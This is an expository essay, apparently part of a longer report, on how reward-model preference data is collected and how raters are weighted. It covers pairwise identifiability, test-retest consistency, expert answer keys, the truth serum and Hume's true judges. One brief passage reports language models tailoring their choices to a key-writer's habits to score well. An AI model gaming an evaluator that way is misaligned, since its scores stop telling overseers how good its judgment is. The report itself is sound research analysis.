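The clue disappears if nobody records who cast each vote. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, proved this for data in which each person makes one choice between two answers. Suppose half the population scores answers in exactly the opposite way to the other half. If people in one half choose A over B 90% of the time, people in the other half do so 10% of the time, and the average is 50%, as it is for every other pair. The data would look the same if everyone had tossed a coin, however many people took part.

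Asking people to choose among three answers can distinguish a divided group from one choosing at random. Suppose half the people firmly rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every two-way comparison splits evenly, as it would if people chose at random. But when everyone picks a favourite from all three, nobody picks B, whereas people choosing at random would pick B a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues show that, under some conditions, three-way choices are enough to recover the whole mix of preferences. One condition is that each person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, such as relevance and style.

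Researchers at MIT and Nanyang Technological University proved a related result, presented in April 2026. According to *When it comes to predicting people’s preferences* (MIT News), they showed that two-way comparisons cannot reveal correlations, such as whether people who like one kind of answer also tend to like another. Rankings of three options can reveal them, as can best-of-three choices combined with best-of-two choices.

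An even split can also mean that raters saw no difference but had to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference, and can't separate random choices, a lasting split between raters and hidden ties. A developer could average out random choices, serve divided users differently, and rewrite or drop a question where neither answer is better. Letting raters abstain reveals the ties, and asking the same rater again helps separate a lasting split from random choices.

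The strictest of these results doesn't apply to MultiPref because it records who cast each vote, with an average of 184 votes per rater. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) includes a proof that the usual kinds of estimator can't measure how much preferences vary between users without a record of who gave each response. Recording identities is therefore necessary, but it doesn't help a method that reduces each rater to one score.

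### Who judged the improved models?

The benchmark gains of RGPO and RE-PO can't show whether the raters who lost influence were wrong, because AI judges decided which answers were better. If a judge has the same preferences as the majority, a model trained to ignore the minority will score higher even when the minority's choices were sound. The length adjustment removes one known bias of AI judges but not a general preference for certain styles or values. Cao and colleagues found similar gains when they repeated their MultiPref evaluation with a different AI judge, so the result isn't specific to one judge, but the two language models may well share preferences. In a more informative test, human raters with both high and low reliability scores would compare the models, and the two groups' answers would be reported separately.

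A few factual seed questions would also make the reliability estimates easier to interpret. The developer can easily include them in the Dawid-Skene method by fixing their labels at the known answers in every round, which helps prevent a mistaken majority from reversing the labels on factual pairs. The developer can also compare each rater's score on the seeds with their reliability estimate. Someone who agrees with the consensus 70% of the time but gets 95% of the seeds right is probably not careless, and the developer should look at where that person disagrees before reducing their weight.

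## Repeating questions to test whether a rater has a stable preference

The methods in the previous section compare raters with one another, so people with unusual values can look careless. Asking raters the same questions again and comparing their answers with their own earlier ones avoids this. In the example of ten raters, the three who favour refusal would repeat all their choices, while careless raters with the same estimated accuracy would repeat 58% of theirs.

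Self-consistency needs no answer key, so a developer can measure it even on questions about values. The simplest test is to show a rater the same pair of answers again later. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. At $0.50 per label, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project. The developer can also reword the question without changing its meaning, or swap the order of the answers. Swapping catches raters who always click the left-hand answer, which exact repeats can't detect.

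The score is the share of repeats on which the rater makes the same choice. If a rater picks one of the two answers with probability p each time, the expected score is

s = p² + (1 − p)²

A rater who guesses scores 50%, and one who makes the same choice 87% of the time scores about 77%. On pairs with a right answer, a rater's accuracy can't be higher than (1 + √(2s − 1))/2, where s is the score. For a score of 77%, that limit is 87%. But accuracy could be as low as 13%, because a rater who makes the wrong choice 87% of the time also scores 77%.

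### Why people contradict themselves

Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, compared answers that the same Americans gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several political issues, their earlier answers poorly predicted their later ones. He concluded that many people had no real opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

Other people care about the question but have no ready-made ranking of the options. Slovic (1995) argues in *The construction of preference* that they often construct a preference when asked, so the result depends on how the question is put. In one experiment on a casino floor, gamblers considered two bets, each worth nine chips on average. One offered a high chance of a small win and the other a low chance of a large win. The gamblers chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet then set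 a higher selling price on the riskier one. Slovic explains that stating a price draws attention to the size of the win, while choosing draws attention to the odds.

A rater might likewise choose answer A in a comparison but give B the higher score when rating each separately. Some of the people in these experiments kept reversing their preferences between formats, so repeating a question in one format would not reveal the inconsistency.

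In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people in 53 surveys the same two-option question twice within a few minutes, usually about which of two candidates they preferred. On average, 23% changed their answer, and better wording made no clear difference. Jenke and King attribute much of the switching to randomness in how people decide, and doubt that missing opinions or badly worded questions explain most of it. In eight other experiments, they told people which candidate was more likely to be better for them, and about half still didn't choose that candidate every time.

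A switching rate of 23% when a question is asked twice could mean that every rater picks their preferred answer 87% of the time. It could also mean that 46% of raters choose between the two answers at random and the rest always give the same answer. Asking each rater the same question several more times could distinguish these cases.

### Contradictions in two preference datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM, where raters score answers from 1 to 100, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical prompts. They counted two prompts as similar if their cosine similarity was above 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair of similar prompts inconsistent if the same rater's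 two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of such differences.

| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Inconsistent share for the median rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) | 37% |

They then narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were all the same, and classified each by its probable cause.

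| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?", in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

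The researchers classified cases partly by whether they thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 small-talk cases were classified as non-attitudes. The other seven non-attitudes were about facts, and none were about values. This small sample does not support the idea that raters lack opinions on the value questions that matter most for alignment. It fits better with Slovic's account, since three of the four value-laden cases were classified as constructed preferences.

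### Checking the matches for false alarms

Many of the flagged pairs were not contradictions, because in PRISM the researchers matched prompts but not answers. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. A rater who scores a good answer 80 and a bad answer to the same prompt 40 is doing what the developer asked. In a robustness check in the paper's appendix, 55% of a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent. PRISM shows raters several answers to one prompt, so this figure probably reflects mostly differences between answers. The 56% for the median rater seems to come from the same larger pool.

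The 44 strictest cases may still include false alarms. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that scores cluster at 50, where the slider starts, so the greeting's score of 50 may mean only that the rater didn't move it. Later turns of a PRISM conversation show two texts from the same model, which can be identical, and the filtering steps Ghafouri and colleagues list don't exclude pairs from a single screen. Identical replies can also follow different conversations, and "You're welcome!" may deserve a lower score after bad advice. The 44 cases also don't give a rate of inconsistency, because Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many identical items received similar scores.

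In PluriHarms, all the matches came from seven pairs of prompts. The researchers' analysis found that the two prompts were not equivalent in four of these pairs, and they expected raters to score one as more harmful. In one such pair, one prompt asked how to gain the trust of children under 12, and the other asked the same about teenagers aged 14 to 16. The appendix implies that in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater scored the expected prompt as more harmful by more than 15 points. The headline rate counts these correct distinctions as inconsistencies.

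The three equivalent pairs provide better evidence. On these, 17% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. But the average scores for these two prompts differed by 15 points, so raters as a group may have seen a difference that the researchers didn't.

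Studies designed to repeat questions avoid these matching problems. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices over two weeks with the patients' positions randomly switched. In the larger of their two studies, participants made their usual choice about 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the answer, and 86% to 88% of the time when people were divided. Someone who makes their usual choice 87% of the time will answer the same question differently about 23% of the time when asked twice, which matches Jenke and King's average.

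Real inconsistency is common on contested questions and rare on easy ones. A developer who compares raters' scores should give them the same repeated pairs, or equally difficult ones. Otherwise, a rater who happens to get the hard cases will look unreliable.

### More consistent raters see more harm

Ghafouri and colleagues also reported that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half.

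Neither result comes from repeated questions. The researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how much the scores varied. But prompts within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose two raters score five prompts about child safety, ranging from a parent's question to a predator's request. One gives scores of 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, and the other gives 10, 30, 60, 90 and 100. If the random sets have an average variance of 1,000 for both raters, their ratios are about 0.02 and 1.5. The second rater looks far less consistent, although neither judged anything twice and the second may have read more carefully.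 Raters who condemn everything in a theme get low ratios, which could explain part of the 13-point gap.

Filtering would also raise the average score by less than the gap between the two groups. Dropping the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points, half the gap. Giving the more consistent half three times the weight would raise it by about 3.3.

To test the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, but also on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't report how many would change with a random half, so it is unclear how much of the 18.6% is due to consistency.

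Even so, if consistent raters are stricter, giving them more weight makes the reward model stricter, and the language model will probably refuse more requests. A developer might want that, but should not describe it as removing noise, because the permissive raters' ratios don't show whether they are careless or are distinguishing dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous.

### What a consistency weight would reward

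Ghafouri and colleagues propose using self-consistency as the multiplier in the weighted loss described earlier. A rater's weight could be their average or lowest score across several tests, such as repeats, rewordings and swaps. They say it is still an open question whether such weights or filters would improve a reward model.

If a rater's weight is s, the share of repeated questions on which their choices match, a rater who guesses gets 0.5, half the weight of someone who always gives the same answer. A weight of 2s − 1 would give the guesser zero and a rater with a score of 77% a weight of 0.54. The researchers' suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater is enough to detect many guessers, but with 20 repeats, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points.

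A single weight per rater may also miss most of the inconsistency. In PluriHarms, raters' traits barely predicted their inconsistency ratios. Lasting differences between raters accounted for about a ninth of the variation that traits left unexplained, and differences between themes accounted for half.

Jenke and King did find patterns in who switches answers. People aged 61 and over switched about 11 percentage points less often than those aged 18 to 25. People who were very preoccupied with personal worries switched 13 points more often than those who weren't preoccupied. The two studies measured different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. But if raters resemble these survey respondents, weighting them by how consistently they answer repeated questions would reduce the influence of younger people and people with money or health problems. Jenke and King warn that researchers who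 filter respondents must acknowledge that their results describe a different group.

A rater can also be consistent by following a crude rule. Someone who always picks the longer answer passes every repeat, rewording and swap, and an annotator who calls every text "neutral" is perfectly self-consistent. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, found signs that two of their three annotators had begun labelling mechanically. Raters who secretly let a language model answer for them may also score well, since the respondents Jenke and King simulated with a language model switched answers much less often than people did.

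More careful raters can score worse on tests that repeat questions. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Those who weighed more facts about the patients changed more often, and so did those who took longer to answer. People who rush also switch often. In Jenke and King's surveys, people who spent only two seconds on a question switched about as often as if they had tossed a coin, and the rate levelled off at 22% after about ten seconds. A developer could therefore discard very fast answers without penalising slow ones.

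Some changes of mind are improvements. Many participants in the kidney study relied on fewer facts in later sessions, which could mean that they were tired or that they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and suggest also asking people for their reasons. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares annotators' labels for the same texts before and after practice, to study how their competence develops. In that setting, a changed label may be a sign of learning. The next section discusses whether a view formed after reflection counts as more correct.

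Other changes are systematic but don't improve the judgments. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide Sumerian myths into segments and label them, then do it again months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places both times, but the two sets of labels followed a similar sequence starting one step apart. A simple agreement score would count this shift as many separate errors.

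Repeating questions also can't detect a rater who reads "helpful" differently from everyone else. A rater who takes it to mean "kind", for example, may choose the kinder answer every time. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single annotator labelled the grammar of medieval Latin texts and agreed with their own earlier labels more than 99% of the time. The paper points out that this shows stability, not that a second annotator would have made the same choices. A developer can look for different readings by interviewing raters about how they decide, or by replacing "which is more helpful?" with separate questions about accuracy and tone. The developer can also use statistical tests to look for groups of raters who read a criterion differently.

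Because inconsistency depends more on the subject than on the rater, repeated questions may be more useful for finding bad questions than bad raters. If many raters contradict themselves on greetings, the developer can stop collecting preferences about them. If many contradict themselves on a refusal, the developer can add an "unsure" option or ask raters which considerations they were weighing. These changes improve the data without giving anyone's values less weight.

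## What can count as the right answer to a value-laden question

Asking a rater the same question again can show that their preference is stable, but not that it is right. To score value-laden judgments the way Cooke scores forecasts, a developer needs an answer key, and it is not obvious where the answers would come from.

Cooke's experts estimate things that someone can later observe. In the Dutch study of office rents, the target questions were about the rents of particular properties, and Cooke and Goossens report that the analysts looked up the actual rents a year later. Analysts would have no such record to check if the question were which of two answers is kinder.

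Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their father had chest pain, they told him it was probably indigestion, and he died of a heart attack that night. The user asks if it was their fault. Answer A is "No. Nothing you did could have made any difference." Answer B explains that early treatment can save lives, but that people often mistake heart attacks for indigestion and most would have given the same advice. The developer asks raters which answer is kinder, and could score their choices against at least six kinds of answer key.

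### Facts and written standards

Part of the judgment is factual. Answer A makes a claim that nobody can support, because earlier treatment might have saved the father. The developer could ask raters to mark unsupported statements and score their marks against the medical evidence. A judgment of kindness also depends on predictions, such as whether the user will feel better next month or learn that the comforting answer was untrue. Researchers could test some of these predictions by following up with bereaved people who received each kind of answer.

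A factual key measures whether raters know the facts their judgment depends on, but it can't settle the value question that remains. Two raters might agree that A is unsupported, that it comforts people at first and that many of them later learn the truth, yet still disagree about whether giving it is kind.

The developer can settle that question by setting a written standard. The standard might state that a kind answer never includes a false reassurance, which would make B correct. Where the standard is unclear, its writers decide the case, and their decisions become part of the answer key. This also helps with raters who interpret a word differently, whom test-retest scores can't detect.

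Scores against such a key measure how well raters understand and apply the standard, which is what a developer needs for, say, a consistent policy on refusals. But a rater who thinks the standard is wrong, perhaps rightly, scores low for saying so. The hardest cases have no clear answer in the text, so scores on them mostly measure how well raters can guess what its authors think.

### A panel of experts

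Grief counsellors have seen many bereaved people react to honest and dishonest comfort, so the developer might use the counsellors' choices as the answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built this kind of key for judging which of two AI safety research proposals is better, which is also hard to verify. They built it to test language models, but it could also be used to score people.

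A language model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them judged each set of three, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

The final key has 92 pairs of proposals. Each label comes from one researcher who was strongly confident after the discussion and whose scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues then checked the labels against the scores of researchers who had not been in that discussion. Excluding seven ties, those scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time. The team had dropped some pairs to stop a few proposals from dominating the key, and other ways of choosing which pairs to drop gave between 70% and 82% agreement.

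Agreement was much lower before the team selected the clear cases. The table shows how often researchers preferred the same proposal for a question as the pair they had not talked to.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The rise in agreement from 53% to 68% that Baig and colleagues highlight combines the effects of discussion and of keeping only the confident judgments. Discussion alone did not raise agreement overall, and the 68% is based on only 65 comparisons. Experienced researchers seem to agree about some proposals, and their confidence seems to help identify these, but on most pairs they agreed no more often than chance.

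The key also relies heavily on two researchers, who supplied 38 and 27 of its 92 labels, while four others supplied none. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

The recorded discussions give some idea of what a factual key could add. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9%, someone didn't know about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, which an experiment could test. Only 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. The categories are rough, and 19% fitted none of them, but about half of the disagreements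 seem to have been about facts.

### What a ceiling of 77% means for scoring

If experts match an expert key only 77% of the time, a developer needs to know why the experts disagree to interpret a rater's score of, say, 70%.

Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better and each expert independently picks it with probability a. Two experts then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is 0.77 when a is about 0.87. About 13% of the labels would be wrong, so a perfect judge would score only about 87%. Because wrong labels bring good and weak raters' scores closer together, measuring an accuracy of 70% to within ten points would take about 160 seeds instead of 81.

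The developer can correct the scores with the formula used earlier for flipped labels, this time applied to the key:

true accuracy = (score − 0.13) / 0.74

A score of 77% then means an accuracy of about 87%, and the log-odds weight rises from 1.2 to 1.9.

Now suppose that the experts belong to two equally large schools with different priorities. Members of the same school always agree, and members of different schools agree on 54% of pairs. The average agreement is again 77%, but no label is wrong. If someone from one school writes the key, half of the experts score 100% and the other half score 54%, barely better than guessing. The key has no mistakes to correct for, and using the scores as weights would silence one school.

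An average of 77% can't distinguish these cases, so a developer should check how often each pair of experts agrees. In *TASTE*, the researchers' individual rates of agreement before discussion ranged from 45% to 61%, but each rate was based on only 12 to 53 comparisons, too few to show whether there were distinct schools of thought.

Scores far above the ceiling should also worry a developer. If 13% of the labels are wrong, a rater can score 95% only by predicting the key-writer's mistakes or tastes. When Baig and colleagues gave language models examples of researchers' past scores, the models often looked for the techniques each researcher liked. One model chose the proposal that better fitted the habits of the most frequent key-writer, whom its explanation described as "a conservative scorer". Human raters who get feedback on their seed answers could learn to do the same.

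### A forecast of what people will prefer

A developer can make the question checkable by asking what share of a particular group will prefer each answer. Li and colleagues trained their judge models to predict this share. Suppose the developer plans to survey bereaved adults about the two answers, and raters first predict what share will find B kinder. If the result is 62%, a prediction of 60% was good and one of 20% was bad, whichever answer the rater prefers.

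Because the share is a quantity, raters can give percentiles for it, such as 45%, 60% and 75%. Cooke's calibration and information scores then apply unchanged.

With a strictly proper scoring rule and many seed questions, the developer can score raters against one randomly chosen person's answer per question instead of running a large survey for each. If the true share is 62%, a rater who states 62% can expect a Brier score of 0.24, and one who states 90% can expect a worse score of 0.31. Li and colleagues found that a judge model trained on 50,000 prompts with one label each did better than one trained on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. But the two versions also used different training methods, and the labels came from a language model playing various personas, so the result is only weak evidence about how best to spend a human survey budget.

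Forecasting measures how well a rater knows other people's views. That is valuable, but a rater can predict the majority's answer perfectly and still think it is mistaken. The majority might prefer A only because they don't know that early treatment helps. The answer can also depend on the choice of population, since bereaved adults may want something different from adults in general.

A good forecasting record justifies giving more weight to a rater's forecasts, but not to the rater's own preferences. Someone who knows exactly how many people want a religious reply has no special claim to decide whether the model should give one. A developer who wants to follow the population's preferences should combine the raters' forecasts and leave out their own preferences.

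### The rater's own view after reflection

The answer key could also be what raters themselves conclude after learning more and having time to think. Someone might choose A within twenty seconds, then read about survival rates and about people who discovered that a comforting story was false, and choose B a week later. The first choice was a mistake by the rater's own standards, so the key doesn't rely on anyone else's values.

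In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls proposed testing moral principles against "considered judgments", those that informed, sympathetic people make when they are calm and have nothing to gain. His conditions describe how people judge, not what they must conclude.

One practical difficulty is that the organiser can steer the result by choosing the information and its order. As the kidney experiments showed, a changed answer can also come from tiredness as well as from insight. And because each rater is scored against their own later views, a rater who never reconsiders anything would score 100%. A high score means that a rater's first impressions predict their later views, not that those views are better than anyone else's.

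For these reasons, reflection is better used for collecting labels than for scoring raters. If a choice made after reflection is good enough to serve as an answer key, the developer can train on it directly, at least for important pairs where the developer can spare the extra time.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

In 2004, Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a way of scoring people without an answer key. Respondents answer a question and also predict how others will answer it. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same information to find the correct answer. Its "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

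Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large and historic city. The capital is Harrisburg, and the people who know this also know that most others don't, so they too predict a majority for "yes". The actual share of "yes" answers is then lower than the average prediction, which makes "no" surprisingly popular.

The rule uses information that neither votes nor confidence can provide. Prelec and colleagues compare this question with whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In their model of ideal respondents, two thirds answer "yes" to both questions. Those who say yes are 67% confident and those who say no are 83% confident in both cases. Only their predictions differ:

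| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Share predicted by people who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Share predicted by people who say no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The truth serum turns the same numbers into a score for each person:

answer score = ln(actual share giving that answer / geometric average of the predicted shares)

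On the Philadelphia question, people who correctly say no score ln(0.333/0.180), or 0.62, and people who say yes score ln(0.667/0.807), or −0.19. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. People who say no average −0.01 on it, and people who say yes average −0.11. If both scores count equally, the totals are 0.61 for no and −0.31 for yes (added before rounding). A developer could average such scores over many questions and use them to weight raters.

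The surprisingly popular rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 factual questions. The questions covered state capitals, trivia, photographs of skin lesions whose biopsy results the researchers knew, and the prices of artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority vote of professionals was right only 10% of the time. The professionals knew that most art is cheap, and a majority vote counted this shared knowledge again for every voter. The rule corrected for this by requiring only about a quarter of the votes for the high price.

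Later evidence is mixed. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* tested the rule on future events. The rule had no advantage when respondents lacked specialist knowledge, but it gave the most accurate predictions with experts. In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) gave more weight to forecasters whose predictions about others suggested expertise. Their method beat existing ones on 500 two-option problems, and it would be useful when nobody has a track record. But all these tests needed known answers to show that the methods worked.

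Prelec and colleagues suggest using their rule for questions such as artistic merit but did not test it on such questions. They asked people whether they liked each artwork and how many others would like it, then left those answers out of the analysis. It is hard to see what they could have checked those answers against.

On value-laden questions, the rule can go wrong even if everyone is honest. Suppose 60% of raters find answer A kinder, but raters on average predicted 75%, so B is surprisingly popular. If the people who chose B noticed an unsupported claim in A and knew that most others would miss it, B is probably the better-informed choice, as in the Philadelphia example. Now suppose the two answers are a secular and a religious message of sympathy. If 40% of raters prefer the religious message and the average prediction was 25%, the rule selects it. But this only means that raters underestimated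 how many people prefer it, which doesn't justify sending it to everyone.

The scores can also depend on how well known a group's views are, and they don't measure how well its members understand kindness. If 15% of raters hold an opinion and everyone predicted 5%, each rater who holds it scores 1.10. If everyone predicted 30%, because supporters of the opinion are often in the news, each scores −0.69.

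The theory rules out such misjudgments by assuming that respondents start from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses related methods to train language models, calls this assumption unrealistic and the biggest barrier to practical use. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies the truth serum itself to models that agree too readily with users. It cites earlier evidence, again about facts, that surprisingly likely answers were more often true on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions.

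Prelec designed the truth serum to reward honest reports of opinion, and this may be its best use with raters. A person can honestly report a wrong opinion, so the payment would encourage care without certifying anyone's judgment. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) develops a payment for comparisons in which each person judges only one pair. If A is better than B, A should beat a third answer C more often than B does. A rater who chooses A can therefore earn a bonus of 1 when someone else prefers A to C, and pay a penalty of 1 when someone else prefers B to C. If A beats C 80% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, choosing A earns 0.2 on average and choosing B loses 0.2.

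This works if raters treat their own preference as evidence of what others prefer. A rater who prefers B but knows that most people prefer A would lose money by answering honestly. Chen and colleagues assume that people share a ranking and report it with some noise. That is reasonable for judgments of clarity but not of religious comfort.

### Hume's true judges

Philosophers discussed using expert judgment as the answer key long before reward models existed. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume asked how some judgments of beauty could be better than others if beauty depends on how people feel. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, except that one tastes a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

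Hume concluded that people differ in what they can perceive. His "true judges" have good sense, fine perception and practice, have compared many works, and are free from prejudice. For Hume, the standard of taste is what these judges agree on.

The usual objection is that this is circular. If good poems are the ones true judges admire, and true judges are the people who admire good poems, nobody can identify either without first identifying the other. Hume partly anticipated this objection. He wrote that whether someone has good sense and lacks prejudice is a question "of fact, not of sentiment", so people can investigate it without first agreeing about the poems. Peter Kivy developed this defence in *Hume's Standard of Taste: Breaking the Circle* (1967), arguing that people can recognise at least some of a true judge's qualities outside the arts.

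The reply applies well to raters. A developer can test whether someone reads carefully, notices a hidden insult, has seen many such answers, and has no stake in the result, without asking which answer is kinder. The barrel was that kind of test. It confirmed that the men could taste iron and leather, but not that a little leather makes wine worse.

It is less clear why other people should follow such judges. In *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002), Jerrold Levinson asked why someone who enjoys lesser works should care what ideal critics enjoy. He answered that the critics' record with works that have pleased people across centuries makes them good guides to what else is rewarding. For preference data, this suggests checking whether users are still glad months later that they got the answers a rater recommended. This outcome would also be observable, but using it would assume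 that what users are glad of is what matters.

Hume also accepted that some disagreements between equally good judges have no solution, because they come from differences in temperament or in the customs of an age or country. A man may prefer Ovid at twenty and Horace at forty, and Hume called such preferences "innocent and unavoidable". A developer who followed him would use skill tests to give less weight to people who missed something, and would stop weighting once only differences of temperament or custom were left.

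### Moral experts

Questions about refusals and honesty are moral questions, so a developer might look for experts in morality. Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that such people can exist. In his view, someone who understands moral concepts, knows how to argue, and has time to collect facts and think should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without these advantages.

Even if that is true, we may be unable to tell who these people are. Sarah McGrath raised this problem in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). People can check a weather forecaster's predictions by looking outside, but they have no similarly independent way to check a moral judgment. They can only compare it with other moral judgments, including their own.

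Others object to moral deference even when the expert is right. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills argued that someone who accepts a moral view because someone else holds it may know that an act is wrong without understanding why, and understanding matters for acting well in new situations. A preference label has a similar weakness, because it records a verdict without the reasons. If experts' judgments are to guide a model in unfamiliar cases, their explanations may help more than giving their votes extra weight.

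In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch defends deferring to other people's moral judgment. He imagines someone who has often supported wars and later regretted it, while a friend judged the same wars correctly from the start. By this person's own later standards, the friend has a better record, and ignoring it would put other people at greater risk of being wronged. The example comes close to a scoring method because it uses one person's considered views as the answer key for someone else's first impressions. But it works only for people whose considered views agree with the friend's.

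In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether professional ethicists at least judge moral dilemmas more consistently than other people. They gave philosophers, other academics and members of the public pairs of dilemmas in different orders. In one pair, the choices were whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether to push someone in front of it to stop it. The order influenced philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, and affected which general moral principles the philosophers then endorsed.

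In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to pause and consider other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effects of order and wording, and neither did familiarity with the dilemmas or self-reported expertise on them. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five known biases, with somewhat better results. The ethicists also showed some of the biases, but had a slight advantage in some cases.

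These experiments are good evidence against giving ethicists much more weight on quick choices between two options. They are weak evidence about the work ethicists usually do, such as finding an overlooked consideration or an inconsistency in a policy. A developer writing a standard could employ ethicists for that work. Even if the ethicists had done better, the experiments would have shown only that they were consistent, not that they were right.

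### The dilemma for seed questions

When a developer scores raters' judgment on values, seeds with undisputed answers may not test their judgment on disputed matters. Almost everyone agrees that it is unkind to mock a grieving user, so a seed about this identifies only raters who aren't paying attention. Using seeds with disputed answers does test that judgment, but somebody has to choose the answers, and raters then gain weight by sharing that person's view.

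Even when the target questions are factual, easy-to-check seed questions can fail to measure expertise. Cooke and Goossens cite evidence that experts' performance on almanac questions doesn't predict their performance in their own field. In a study of space debris, the seed questions were on the right subject. They covered the number of tracked particles released each year, but the experts didn't know the figures for individual years and guessed that the number was growing steadily. If seed questions this close to the target questions can fail to measure what experts know, a question about mockery is unlikely to show who should decide between honesty and comfort.

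One reply is that seed questions with undisputed answers can test abilities that any good judgment requires, as Hume's response to the charge of circularity suggests. A rater who can't see that one of two answers makes an unsupported claim is poorly placed to compare them, whatever the rater values. This justifies giving less weight to raters who fail these questions but not ranking those who pass, so the weights should level off once a rater has shown the necessary skills.

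A second reply is to accept disputed seeds but be open about what they measure. A company may be entitled to decide how its own product handles refusals, just as a newspaper decides on its house style. It can then score raters on how well they apply its policy. The company should call this score agreement with the policy, not accuracy, and publish who wrote the answer key. It can then no longer claim that highly weighted raters have better values.

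Forecasts offer the best way around the dilemma, because people who disagree about a question can still agree on who believes what. The developer could ask raters to predict what share of religious users and what share of secular users would prefer each message of sympathy, then check both predictions against surveys. In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a related test, the ideological Turing test, in which people try to explain an opposing view so well that its supporters can't tell them from one of their own. A rater who knows only one side would do badly on either test, whichever side it is.

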